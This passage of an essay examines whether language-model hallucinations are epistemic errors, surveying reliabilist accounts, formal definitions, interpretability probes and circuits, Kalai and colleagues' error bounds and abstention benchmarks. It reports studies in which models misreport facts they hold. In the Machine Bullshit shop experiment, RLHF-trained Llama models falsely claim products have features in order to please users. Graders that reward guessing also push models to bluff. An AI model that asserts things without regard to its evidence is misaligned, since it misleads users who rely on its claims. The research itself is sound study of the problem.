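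A correct answer to a reworded question doesn't prove that the model had registered the truth when it answered the original question falsely. The information may have been stored but inaccessible at that point, or the correct answer may have been a lucky guess. But if the model had registered the truth, its error was misreporting rather than ignorance, like that of a doctor who reads the chart correctly and writes down the wrong dose. More evidence would not have helped, and abstaining would have been the wrong response.

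These cases favour the view that a hallucination is an epistemic error when a system presents as fact something that its information does not adequately support. This view includes the lucky birthday and leaves out fiction. It also includes the misreport, which goes against the system's own information, although the fault there is in the reporting. But if "hallucination" covers any falsehood presented as fact, some hallucinations are not epistemic errors in this sense, such as a date copied faithfully from a respectable but misprinted source.

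### Reliability with and without checking

Reliabilism is one account of adequate support. In Alvin Goldman's formulation, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable psychological process. Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, applies this to language models, partly because reliabilism requires only fairly reliable processes, not infallible ones. Šekrst claims that machines and people raise parallel problems, even if words like "knowledge" mean something different when we apply them to machines. Šekrst doesn't argue that reliabilism is the correct theory of justification, and isn't ready to say that models have beliefs.

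Šekrst argues that a language model without additional support may have little data on a topic and hallucinate too often to count as reliable. Šekrst concludes that language models can be a generally reliable source only if developers use techniques such as adding retrieval, checking the output against a web search, or changing how they train and prompt the model. As evidence, Šekrst cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was factually consistent 97.5% of the time, while some other models hallucinated in 10–20% of cases.

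Šekrst warns that this is only a sample metric. It is also the wrong kind of evidence for the conclusion, because the test measures whether a summary agrees with its source document. A model could score perfectly by accurately summarizing a misprinted register. The figure shows that some models rarely depart from a text they are given, but it is little evidence of how often they are right about the world.

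Including retrieval and checking in the account also changes what we assess, because the process now includes a search program, the documents it finds and whatever compares them with the answer. This makes sense for a question about Kalai's birthday, which a model might be able to look up but can't work out. But the account seems too harsh on a model without retrieval that names the capital of France, since the model will be right almost every time.

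Reliabilists call this difficulty the generality problem. The process that produces any particular answer belongs to many types, some much more reliable than others. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a date for Kalai's birthday, it was answering a question, a question about a birthday, and a question about a birthday that its training text may hardly have mentioned. It might do well on questions in general and fail nearly every time on birthdays that its training text hardly mentions. Šekrst borrows the philosopher Jack Lyons's proposal to identify a process by its algorithm together with the settings that affect how well it works. For a person looking at a tree, the settings include the lighting. For a language model, Šekrst suggests the knowledge base it draws on and the temperature, a number that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens.

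For birthdays, the most important setting is probably how often the fact appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues' result about facts that appear only once is a reason to include this setting. Lyons's approach then sensibly treats the model's answer about France as the product of a reliable process and its answer about Kalai as the product of an unreliable one, even though the same program produced both.

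Some philosophers think that, in addition to being reliable, a model should be able to tell why its answers are well founded. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* suggests that models have a kind of "animal knowledge", which means they reliably get things right without that ability. By the more demanding standard, a model lacks something even when it correctly names the capital of France. This makes hallucinations harder to single out, because the model can't tell why its correct answers are well founded either.

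### Errors and discoveries in scientific models

Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, is also a reliabilist, but works on generative models in science, where going beyond the data is part of the job. Many of these are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic picture or molecule by removing a little of the noise at a time. Rathkopf starts from a definition by Aithal and colleagues, who studied small models of this kind. They classify an output as a hallucination if it falls in a region where real data are very rare:

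$$H_\epsilon(q)=\{x \mid q(x)\le\epsilon\}$$

Here x is an output, q(x) is the probability density of the real data at x, and ε is a small threshold. For example, a model trained on pictures of hands may blend two common arrangements of fingers and produce a hand that no one has. Aithal and colleagues also found that their models' predictions fluctuated unusually while the models were producing such outputs. They removed 95% of the hallucinations by discarding outputs with large fluctuations, and kept the vast majority of the other outputs.

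This definition works in experiments where researchers already know what the real data look like. Rathkopf objects that scientists use generative models to find things that are not in the data. An output unlike anything in the training set could be a mistake or a discovery, and its probability is low either way. The definition would classify a real discovery as a hallucination, and a filter based on the definition would discard it.

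Rathkopf concludes that outputs should be judged against the phenomenon under study, such as the protein or the weather, and not against the training data. An output is then a hallucination if it misrepresents its target when read in the standard way, and if the misrepresentation comes from the model's own generative activity and is not a deliberate simplification, like the frictionless planes in physics textbooks. An error copied from a mislabelled training example does not come from that activity, so Rathkopf gives a birthday misprinted in the training data a different name from one the model invented.

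The phrase "when read in the standard way" matters because people can read the same output in several ways. Rathkopf gives the example of a website that displays computer-generated pictures of cats. The pictures are all misrepresentations if viewers take them as photographs of particular cats, since those cats don't exist, but they are accurate as illustrations of what cats look like.

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, focused more on which errors are dangerous. It introduced the term "corrosive hallucination" for an error that is both epistemically disruptive and resistant to anticipation. A disruptive error changes the conclusions or decisions that people base on the output, and is not a deliberate simplification. An error resists anticipation if researchers have no method for predicting when it is more likely to occur. A false output can therefore stop being corrosive if someone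 finds such a method, even though it is still false.

Rathkopf's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, and its developers warned that it may invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. The system also gives a confidence score for each small part of a prediction. One component learns to produce these scores by comparing predictions with experimentally determined structures. Low-scoring regions appear on screen as noodle-like strands, which biologists know not to take literally. High-scoring predictions have agreed well with later experiments.

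The scores stop many false structures from misleading anyone, although the model still produces them. They also avoid the problem with Aithal and colleagues' definition, because a structure can be very different from the training examples and still receive a high score. Rathkopf argues that we should therefore assess the reliability of the whole scientific workflow, including the checks, and not only the model. Šekrst's emphasis on retrieval suggests a similar conclusion.

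### What carries over to text

Rathkopf's objection to defining hallucinations by low probability applies at least as well to language. "Kalai was born on 3 July" is an ordinary English sentence that doesn't look improbable. A popular myth may be one of the most probable continuations of a prompt, so a filter for improbable text would let it through. The same filter might remove a true sentence that no one has written before, because such a sentence may be very improbable.

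The point about interpretation also explains why the same sentence about July is harmless in a story but an error in an answer. Text is easier to interpret than molecules, since readers can usually tell from the request whether the model is meant to tell a story or state a fact.

Screening is much harder to transfer to chatbots. AlphaFold produces one kind of output, and its developers could train the confidence scores on a large archive of experimental results. A chatbot may be asked about a birthday, a recipe and a point of law. Rathkopf argues that reliable workflows need a mature science of the subject in question, and no such science covers people's birthdays. The 2025 version leaves open whether general-purpose models could eventually become reliable in a similar way.

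Narrower uses of language models look more promising, and law is a good test. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited non-existent cases generated by ChatGPT. A program that looked up every citation would have caught these, but *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure. A model can also cite a real source that does not support its claim. A controlling statute supports a claim about what the law is in a way that a dissenting opinion or a blog post doesn't. Catching that kind of error requires judging how strongly a source supports a claim, which is much harder than confirming that the source exists.

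The idea of resistance to anticipation also needs to account for who is doing the anticipating. Researchers can partly predict which birthdays a model will get wrong, because they can estimate how rarely each one appears in the training text. Ordinary users cannot make that estimate, so a wrong date that the developer could predict may still be a corrosive hallucination for the person who asked.

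### Hallucination as a failure of entailment

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give a formal definition that applies directly to text. They start with a person in a situation h, which includes the person's question, background knowledge and aims. The person could consult material that people have written and draw conclusions from it. The propositions that an idealized person could reach in this way form the set P<sub>human</sub>(h). Alternatively, the person could ask a language model and interpret its answer, which gives the set P<sub>AI</sub>(h). The model's answer is sound if

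$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

The formula requires everything in the model's answer to be something the person could have got from the written material. Any proposition that fails this test is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues call this a failure of entailment, although the formula compares sets of propositions and doesn't test whether one follows logically from another.

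Suppose someone asks what a plant needs for photosynthesis, and the written material gives light, carbon dioxide and water. If the model answers "light and carbon dioxide", the answer is incomplete but sound. If it adds soil, it has hallucinated. If it declines to answer, its answer is the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so a refusal is always sound. This fits the idea that abstaining is better than inventing an answer, but it also means that a model that refused every question would never hallucinate. The definition identifies one kind of error and does not measure how much a model knows.

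Floridi and colleagues treat hallucinations as unwarranted statements. A hallucination can therefore be true by accident, and a false statement may not count as a hallucination if the falsehood was already in the material that the person would have consulted.

However, the formula doesn't fully capture warrant, because it compares what the two routes produce and ignores how the model arrived at its answer. If Kalai's birthday is available in some reliable source, the correct date belongs to P<sub>human</sub>(h), so a lucky guess of that date passes. The guess fails under Floridi and colleagues' verbal definition, which counts an output as unwarranted if the evidence available to the system does not support it. This definition is closer to what the epistemic thesis requires.

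Another doubt comes from Floridi and colleagues' example of the customer-service chatbot of Klarna, a payments company. A user asked the chatbot to write computer code, and it did. Floridi and colleagues count this as the same kind of failure as a false statement, even if the code is correct, because the chatbot's designated source was information about Klarna's services. The chatbot went outside its job, but it did not necessarily claim anything it lacked grounds for. Similarly, a model that adds a correct date to a summary may break its instructions without showing any ignorance.

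### Whether models can be epistemic agents

The most direct objection to all these accounts is that only something capable of knowing can make an epistemic error. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are epistemic agents. They describe text generation as a random walk across a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities and nothing corresponds to truth. They contrast this with human judgement, which draws on perception, memory, goals and causal reasoning. They also argue that people can monitor their own uncertainty but models cannot, so a chatbot that writes "I'm not sure" is not reporting any internal signal.

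*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that if a model cannot know anything, it cannot "mis-know" anything when it hallucinates. The paper says OpenAI's account of hallucination confuses statistics with states of mind, for example by treating a high token probability as confidence. This complaint is partly right. A model can word the same claim in many ways, so the probability of a particular wording isn't the same as confidence in the claim.

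The objection is powerful against the idea that hallucinations are false beliefs, but much weaker against the idea that they are unsupported assertions, because we can judge whether a text has support without considering what its producer believes. An encyclopedia entry can make claims that its references don't support, even though the encyclopedia has no beliefs. A chatbot's answer also differs from Fisher's pebbles because someone asked for it.

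Another reply is to redefine epistemic agency. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow sense, in which an agent reflects on and improves its own beliefs, from a broad sense, in which it changes what others know or how they find things out. They accept that AI systems' agency in the narrow sense is disputed. Their own definition requires only that a system can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shape the information around it. They relate this to reliabilism, under which a system could produce justified outputs without understanding truth if it reliably tracked the truth.

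This definition suits Marchal and colleagues' purpose, which is to decide when people should trust AI systems. It is a less convincing answer to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because a system could greatly influence what people believe without having any beliefs of its own to get wrong. The definition shows why the quality of the outputs matters, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that epistemic errors require a knower.

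The random-walk argument also comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because calling text generation a walk doesn't explain how the network computes the probabilities for each step. That computation may or may not include states that track whether a claim is true. Experiments can also test the claim that models cannot monitor their own uncertainty. If that claim is correct, it would weaken the complaint that a model should have abstained, because the model would have had no internal signal for when to do so.

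### Whether anything goes wrong when an output is false

Another argument is that we can assess a model's outputs, but the false ones are not malfunctions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater stress that the same process produces true and false sentences. If so, the model was working normally in both cases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard ungrounded output as the default, and think output is grounded only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or something outside the model constrains them. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) goes further and argues that even a model's true sentences are true by accident, because the system cannot seek or validate truth. Some people sum this up by saying that everything a language model produces is a hallucination.

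But a single process can still make errors, as a thermometer does, and its behavior can vary. Rathkopf discusses GenCast, an AI weather model that produces many forecasts from different random starting points. When these forecasts differ widely, the prediction is less reliable. In tests, the amount of variation closely matched the size of the actual errors, so the same process that produced the forecasts also gave a usable sign of which predictions to doubt.

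The claim that true outputs are accidental is too sweeping. A model is likely to produce "Paris is the capital of France" partly because many people have written it, and they wrote it partly because it is true. Floridi and colleagues make this point themselves, although they deny that models understand the sentence. The output is connected to the fact through other people's knowledge, as it is when a person has learned the capital from a book. The claim does hold for a correct guess at Kalai's birthday, because the model has no more basis for the true date than for a false one.

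Ackermann and Emanuilov make a more technical version of the argument. They hold that a language model cannot suspend judgement because its architecture always makes it produce another token. On this view, hallucination results from the design, and complaining that the model failed to abstain makes little sense. But a model can produce tokens without asserting an answer, for example by writing "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov's own account of training better explains why models rarely write this. They note that training rewards polished answers and penalizes refusals, which developers can change without changing the architecture.

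### Whose standards a hallucination breaks

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the standards apply only to people. Calling an output an error implies that it ought to have been different, and it seems strange to tell a program what it ought to do. Users give the output its meaning. In Floridi and colleagues' scheme, the human reader turns a string of characters into a proposition, and in Rathkopf's example the cat pictures misrepresent nothing until someone takes them for photographs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes epistemic error as something models and users create together. Ambiguous or leading questions can trigger false answers, most users have no training in phrasing prompts, and people tend to overestimate the answers' reliability.

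This is a good account of how people come to hold false beliefs after using a chatbot, but the user's mistake is separate from the fault in the output. A reader who distrusts chatbots may look up Kalai's birthday and never believe the wrong date, though the answer "3 July" was still unsupported. If someone copies a date into a biography from a story they asked a chatbot to write, the mistake is entirely theirs.

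A thermometer that reads too high is in error by a standard people set for it, but nobody blames the thermometer. Similarly, saying that DeepSeek-V3 should have abstained can mean that a system for answering factual questions would do its job better if it abstained in such cases, without implying that the model neglected a duty. Defenders of the thesis can accept that this makes the criticism partly about the system's design.

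A case involving Air Canada shows how an error and the responsibility for it can belong to different parties. The airline's chatbot told a customer about a refund for bereaved travellers that the company's policy did not offer, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The tribunal had to look at the airline and its customer to decide who should pay, but the chatbot's statement was wrong because it conflicted with the policy.

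## Whether models track truth and the limits of their knowledge

The criticism that DeepSeek-V3 should have abstained when asked for Kalai's birthday is stronger if the model had some internal sign that it lacked the date. On Hicks, Humphries and Slater's bullshit account, models answer without any concern for truth. But if models register what is true, or what information they lack, and this affects their answers, then at least some hallucinations are failures in a system that otherwise tracks truth or the limits of its knowledge. Researchers have looked for evidence of such tracking both inside the models and in their answers.

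### What makes an internal state a representation

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions, shared by many philosophical theories, for a pattern of activations to represent something. The pattern must reliably carry information about the thing, and the model must use that information in producing its output. Engineers often use the word more loosely, for any pattern that correlates with something. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they don't represent its age for the tree, because the tree doesn't use that information. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. For example, a frog's fly-detecting state is wrong when a bee triggers it.

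Grammar provides a simple test case. The right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether a model represents the subject as plural, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's activations alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry the information. The model might still not use it, so researchers then erase the information about number and leave the rest. In one such experiment, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

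The same tools can test whether a model has misrepresented something. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies the subject as plural from the model's activations. If researchers change the activations to represent a singular subject and the model then writes the right verb, it probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. A hallucination would be a misrepresentation in the same sense if the model's activations represented a false claim as true and correcting them fixed the answer.

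Truth is harder to test than grammar because a subject's grammatical number can be read from the sentence, while Kalai's date of birth is a fact about the world. A model's internal state can be wrong about the world only if its function is to carry information about the world, and training a model to predict the next token doesn't obviously give its states that function. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Mollo and Millière that post-training can, because it selects internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. On this view, a model could represent things it has never seen, and whether it does depends on how its developers trained it.

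### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for counting a model's internal state as something like a belief. The state should be accurate on well-settled questions that the model has had every chance to learn about. It should be coherent, so that a model with high confidence that Paris is in France has low confidence that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence does not change the model's confidence in it. It should be uniform, so that researchers can read it the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

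Early probes for truth did badly on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their data included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. Accuracy fell even when the probes were trained on other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe may have learned to detect something like whether a sentence is simple, positive and of the kind found on Wikipedia, which usually accompanies truth but isn't the same as truth.

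Another method looks for coherence directly, so researchers don't need to know the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer can't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method was fragile too. They argue that too many other properties are coherent in the same way, such as being what most Westerners believe.

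These results show that the probes didn't find a general representation of truth, but a better probe might find one, and newer models might differ. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, but by their standards a successful probe alone doesn't show that a model knows which of its statements are true.

### How errors follow from learning the statistics of text

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without looking inside the model. They use a base model's own probabilities to classify statements, and derive in a few steps that the model's error rate must be at least twice the misclassification rate, minus two terms that are usually small.

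Let A be the set of statements that pass as valid, which are those to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Valid statements, drawn from the training distribution p, and random errors each make up half of the test, so twice the sorter's error rate is the share of valid statements it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts:

$$2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \bigl(1-p(A)\bigr) + \frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}$$

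Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must generate accepted errors at a rate of at least |A ∩ E|/|E|. The model also gives some probability to the statements it rejects, and this total differs from 1 − p(A) by at most δ. Some of the total belongs to valid statements, but each of these has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, where |V| is the number of valid statements. The rest must belong to errors. Adding the accepted and rejected errors gives

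$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|} + \bigl(1-p(A)\bigr) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The first two terms on the right are twice the sorter's error rate, so this is the inequality we wanted.

Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so its error rate is 50%. The model's distribution matches the training distribution at the threshold, so δ is zero, and the inequality implies that the model must generate a wrong date at least 99.7% of the time. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

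Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model could predict its training text better by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold together, further training would usually make that change. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they prefer, can make a model's calibration worse.

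The bound for facts that appear only once uses an idea from Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species, there is a roughly 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species the naturalist hasn't caught yet. In the same way, the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else is an estimate of how often a new question will be about a fact the model has never met. If the facts follow no pattern, the model can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

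$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them unique, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less δ. With a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%.

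Language models can make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which produces reasoning text before its answer, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to the model being poorly suited to the task.

The theorem applies to base models and doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered questions from a list, did arithmetic with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would model ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues add that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions can't be answered, but that a model can always abstain.

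None of this shows that a base model internally represents its own ignorance. The model in the birthday example spreads its probability evenly over the dates, but the mathematics does not require it to have a state that represents the lack of information and could lead it to abstain.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 30% chance of being right, perhaps because its training text mentions the month. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer costs three points, the average for guessing is

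$$0.3\times 1 - 0.7\times 3 = -1.8$$

and abstaining is much better. A guess with an 80% chance of being right would still be worth making, since it earns 0.2 points on average.

In general, if the penalty is t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. A penalty of three corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The preprint gives two for this threshold, but its own formula gives three.) Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined used strict right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score an abstention below an answer that contained hallucinations. They propose adding the threshold and the penalty to the instructions of existing tests, as some human exams do.

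This is a good explanation of why developers might end up with models that guess, but it fits two different kinds of model. One kind has an internal sign that its answer is only 30% likely to be right and has learned to answer anyway, like the student who bluffs or Frankfurt's bullshitter. The other has no such sign and produces a date because dates follow questions about birthdays. Changing the grading would help the first kind more easily, because rewarding a model for abstaining at the right times only works if something in the model distinguishes those times from others.

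### Circuits for known and unknown names

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They traced circuits, groups of internal features that together produce a behaviour, and compared questions about familiar and unfamiliar names. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but when asked the same question about "Michael Batkin", it said it could find no record of such an athlete.

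IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default, and that circuits for "known entities" overrode this default when they were active. When Anthropic's researchers asked about Batkin and switched on the features for a known answer, the model replied that he plays chess. Changing the features changed the answer in the way their apparent meaning would suggest, which is evidence that the model uses the information they carry. Other researchers found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and could make it decline questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

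The circuit may also explain how some hallucinations arise. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he didn't write. They suspect that the familiar name was enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. DeepSeek-V3 may have failed similarly, because its training text probably mentioned Kalai's research much more often than his birthday. Nobody has traced that answer, but researchers could test the idea. If it is right, models should invent more about moderately well-known people than about people who don't appear in their training text.

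A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about the person, and its signal for declining to answer also responds to things other than name recognition. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that asking the model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" signal, even for a question it could normally answer. They also found that a feature for difficult problems influences the signal.

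This is the fly-or-bee problem again. The signal was wrong when the model played a child if its function is to register missing knowledge, but right if its function is to register that "I don't know" would be a suitable reply, since a child might well not know. The interventions show that the signal affects whether the model answers, but they can't by themselves establish which of these it represents. The work does count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model's expressions of uncertainty reflect no internal signal at all.

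### Comparing confidence with assertion

A model could have a signal of this kind and still assert things regardless of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure how far a model's claims depend on its confidence. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and treat the probability of its first token as its internal belief, p. They then record whether the model asserts or denies the statement in an ordinary reply, which gives a claim, y, of one or zero. Their "Bullshit Index" is

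$$\text{BI} = 1-|r(p,y)|$$

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. A model that asserts what it has high confidence in and denies what it has low confidence in has an index near zero. So does a systematic liar, who reverses the two, because a liar's claims still depend on what the liar believes. A model whose claims have little to do with its confidence has an index near one. Liang and colleagues use this to distinguish an "honest-mistake" hallucination, which follows from a wrong belief, from a "bullshit" hallucination, which disregards the belief.

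Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to compare two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a user asks for a product with some feature, such as support for 5G, and can see only the prices. The assistant also has a table of features, which shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the entry out.

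The training made false claims far more common. When the table listed the feature as missing, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the table gave no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of the scale, while the share of replies with top marks for satisfaction rose to over 80%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than much more confused about them.

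This is the best experimental support for the bullshit account, but it contradicts one part of that account. Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that a chatbot's relation to the truth is the same whatever it produces. In the shop experiment, that relation changed with training. The model's claims depended fairly strongly on the information in the table before the extra training, and much less afterwards. Indifference to truth seems to come in degrees, and developers can increase it.

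The experiment also shows that a model can fail even when it has the evidence it needs. When the table listed the product as lacking 5G, the model had the information but didn't report it accurately, and abstaining would have been the wrong response. When the entry was missing, the model went beyond its evidence, which is what people usually mean by an epistemic error. A birthday that a model asserts at 30% confidence would also count towards bullshit by the index, so the same answer can be both an epistemic error and bullshit.

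The index treats the probability of a first token in a multiple-choice test as the model's belief. This is debatable, because that probability is another output of the model and may not be what guides an ordinary reply. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street have similar doubts about every common way of measuring a model's confidence. If a model is asked for a number, the randomness of text generation affects its answer. Repeated sampling depends on settings such as temperature, and the probability of a token is not the probability that a claim is true. The correlation also tends to shrink when almost all the claims are the same, so a model that needed very little confidence to say yes could have a high index even though its claims still depended on its confidence.

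It is also hard to generalize from small, older models that the researchers trained specifically to please. After training, claims without evidence became 55.6% more frequent in the shop, but only about 9.4% more frequent across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. An AI judge counted these claims, and human raters often disagreed with one another about what to count.

### How often recent models abstain

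More recent models vary widely in how often they abstain. In August 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* tested 14 models on 3,000 questions each. The questions were split equally among four types: people and things the researchers had invented, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and values removed from a document in the prompt. The models could not use search or write out their reasoning before answering.

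The table gives results for six of the models. The last column is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, counting only answers it gave without qualification.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | False, without qualification | Correct, without qualification | Calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 16.0% | 10.3% | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 42 |
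| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 32.3% | 10.3% | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 39.4% | 3.7% | 74 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 48.9% | 8.5% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 63.1% | 8.9% | 37 |

The researchers chose questions that the models were unlikely to be able to answer, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. The test also came before the strongest models of late 2026, and models usually do better with search and reasoning switched on. Still, systems of the same kind can behave very differently at the limits of their knowledge. In this test, GPT-5.4-mini gave an unqualified false answer almost four times as often as Claude 5 Sonnet.

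Newer models were not always more cautious. Claude 3 Haiku, by far the oldest Claude model in the test, abstained or hedged on 85.9% of questions, about as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku. Models that abstained often were not always well calibrated either. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most cautious model in the test, but when it committed to an answer, its stated confidence poorly predicted whether it was right.

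A model could get a high score for restraint by declining almost everything. To check for this, the researchers put the missing values back into the documents and asked again. The models then answered nearly all of the questions correctly, so they had declined the original questions because the information was missing. This is the best behavioural evidence that models can be sensitive to the limits of the information they are given, though it covers only documents in the prompt.

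A model that notices when a document lacks information may not notice gaps in what it learned in training. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented people and things but eleventh on missing values, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented people and things and first on missing values. Fourteen models are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that a model may have several separate ways of detecting that it lacks information. If so, no single state would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

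The stated confidences also require some caution. The researchers told the models to report a confidence of zero whenever they abstained. One model did so for only 6.9% of its abstentions, and the most compliant model did so for 79.6%. Some models gave figures such as 0.95, which may have expressed confidence that abstaining was right. Human coders also checked a sample of 560 answers and found that the automatic labels had exaggerated the differences between models.

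### Whether tracking truth requires propositions

*Language Without Propositions* argues that language models do not track truth. Truth is a property of propositions, such as that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia, while a language model works with tokens and the relations between them. If the model does not represent propositions, it cannot represent them as true or false. The paper calls this the "truth representation problem" and distinguishes it from the "truth source problem", which is that training text and prompts are unreliable. Better data would solve only the truth source problem.

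The paper therefore also disagrees with the bullshit account. It argues, much as Gunkel and Coghlan do, that a language model can't disregard truth because it has no concept of truth.

The paper defines a proposition by three conditions. It must be a separate unit with a truth value or a probability of being true. It must be possible to find and change it independently of others. And training, design or a trusted source of facts must link it to something in the world that people can check. Editing experiments suggest that language models fail the second condition. In one case, researchers corrected a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and the model then became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia. The paper infers that the model has no dedicated place to store a fact, so changing one disturbs others.

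The paper also accepts contrary evidence. It reports that probing studies have found directions in activation space associated with factual content, and that models represent simple propositions but spread each one over a vast number of vectors. The objection then rests mainly on the demand for independence, which seems too strong. A map can show a town in the right or wrong place, even if moving the town means redrawing the roads around it. People's beliefs aren't independent either, since learning that a colleague lied about one thing may change what we believe about many others. The Namibia experiment shows that facts in the model are entangled and hard to edit, but a state can be entangled with others and still be false.

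The results on negation support the paper better than the results on editing do. "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" have almost the same wording, but only one is true, and the early probes couldn't reliably tell which. If the best probes for current models failed in the same way, we would have good reason to think that models track something close to truth, such as how familiar a statement is, rather than truth itself. If a probe worked on negations and combinations of sentences, and changing the state it read also changed what the model asserted, it would be very hard to maintain that nothing in the model represents truth.

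Another of the paper's arguments relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of those beliefs are true by our own standards. The paper claims that language models hallucinate too pervasively to meet this condition, but that doesn't fit current evidence. The frontier models in *HalluWorld* made almost no mistakes about things directly in view, and the models in the August test read complete documents almost perfectly. Even models that do badly on questions about invented people are mostly right about ordinary matters, which is the kind of background Davidson required.

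Even if the paper is right about propositions, the complaint that a model should have abstained could still be valid. The circuit for known names seems to respond to the name and doesn't need to represent any proposition about the person, but it can still lead a model to decline a question it has no information about. Knowing the limits of its information, at least in this thin sense, may be easier for a model than knowing which statements are true.

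### What would settle the question

The evidence so far comes from different models and methods. The circuits come from one small Claude model, the changes in the Bullshit Index from two small Llama models, and the abstention rates from systems whose internal states the researchers never examined. A more decisive study would combine the methods on a single current model.

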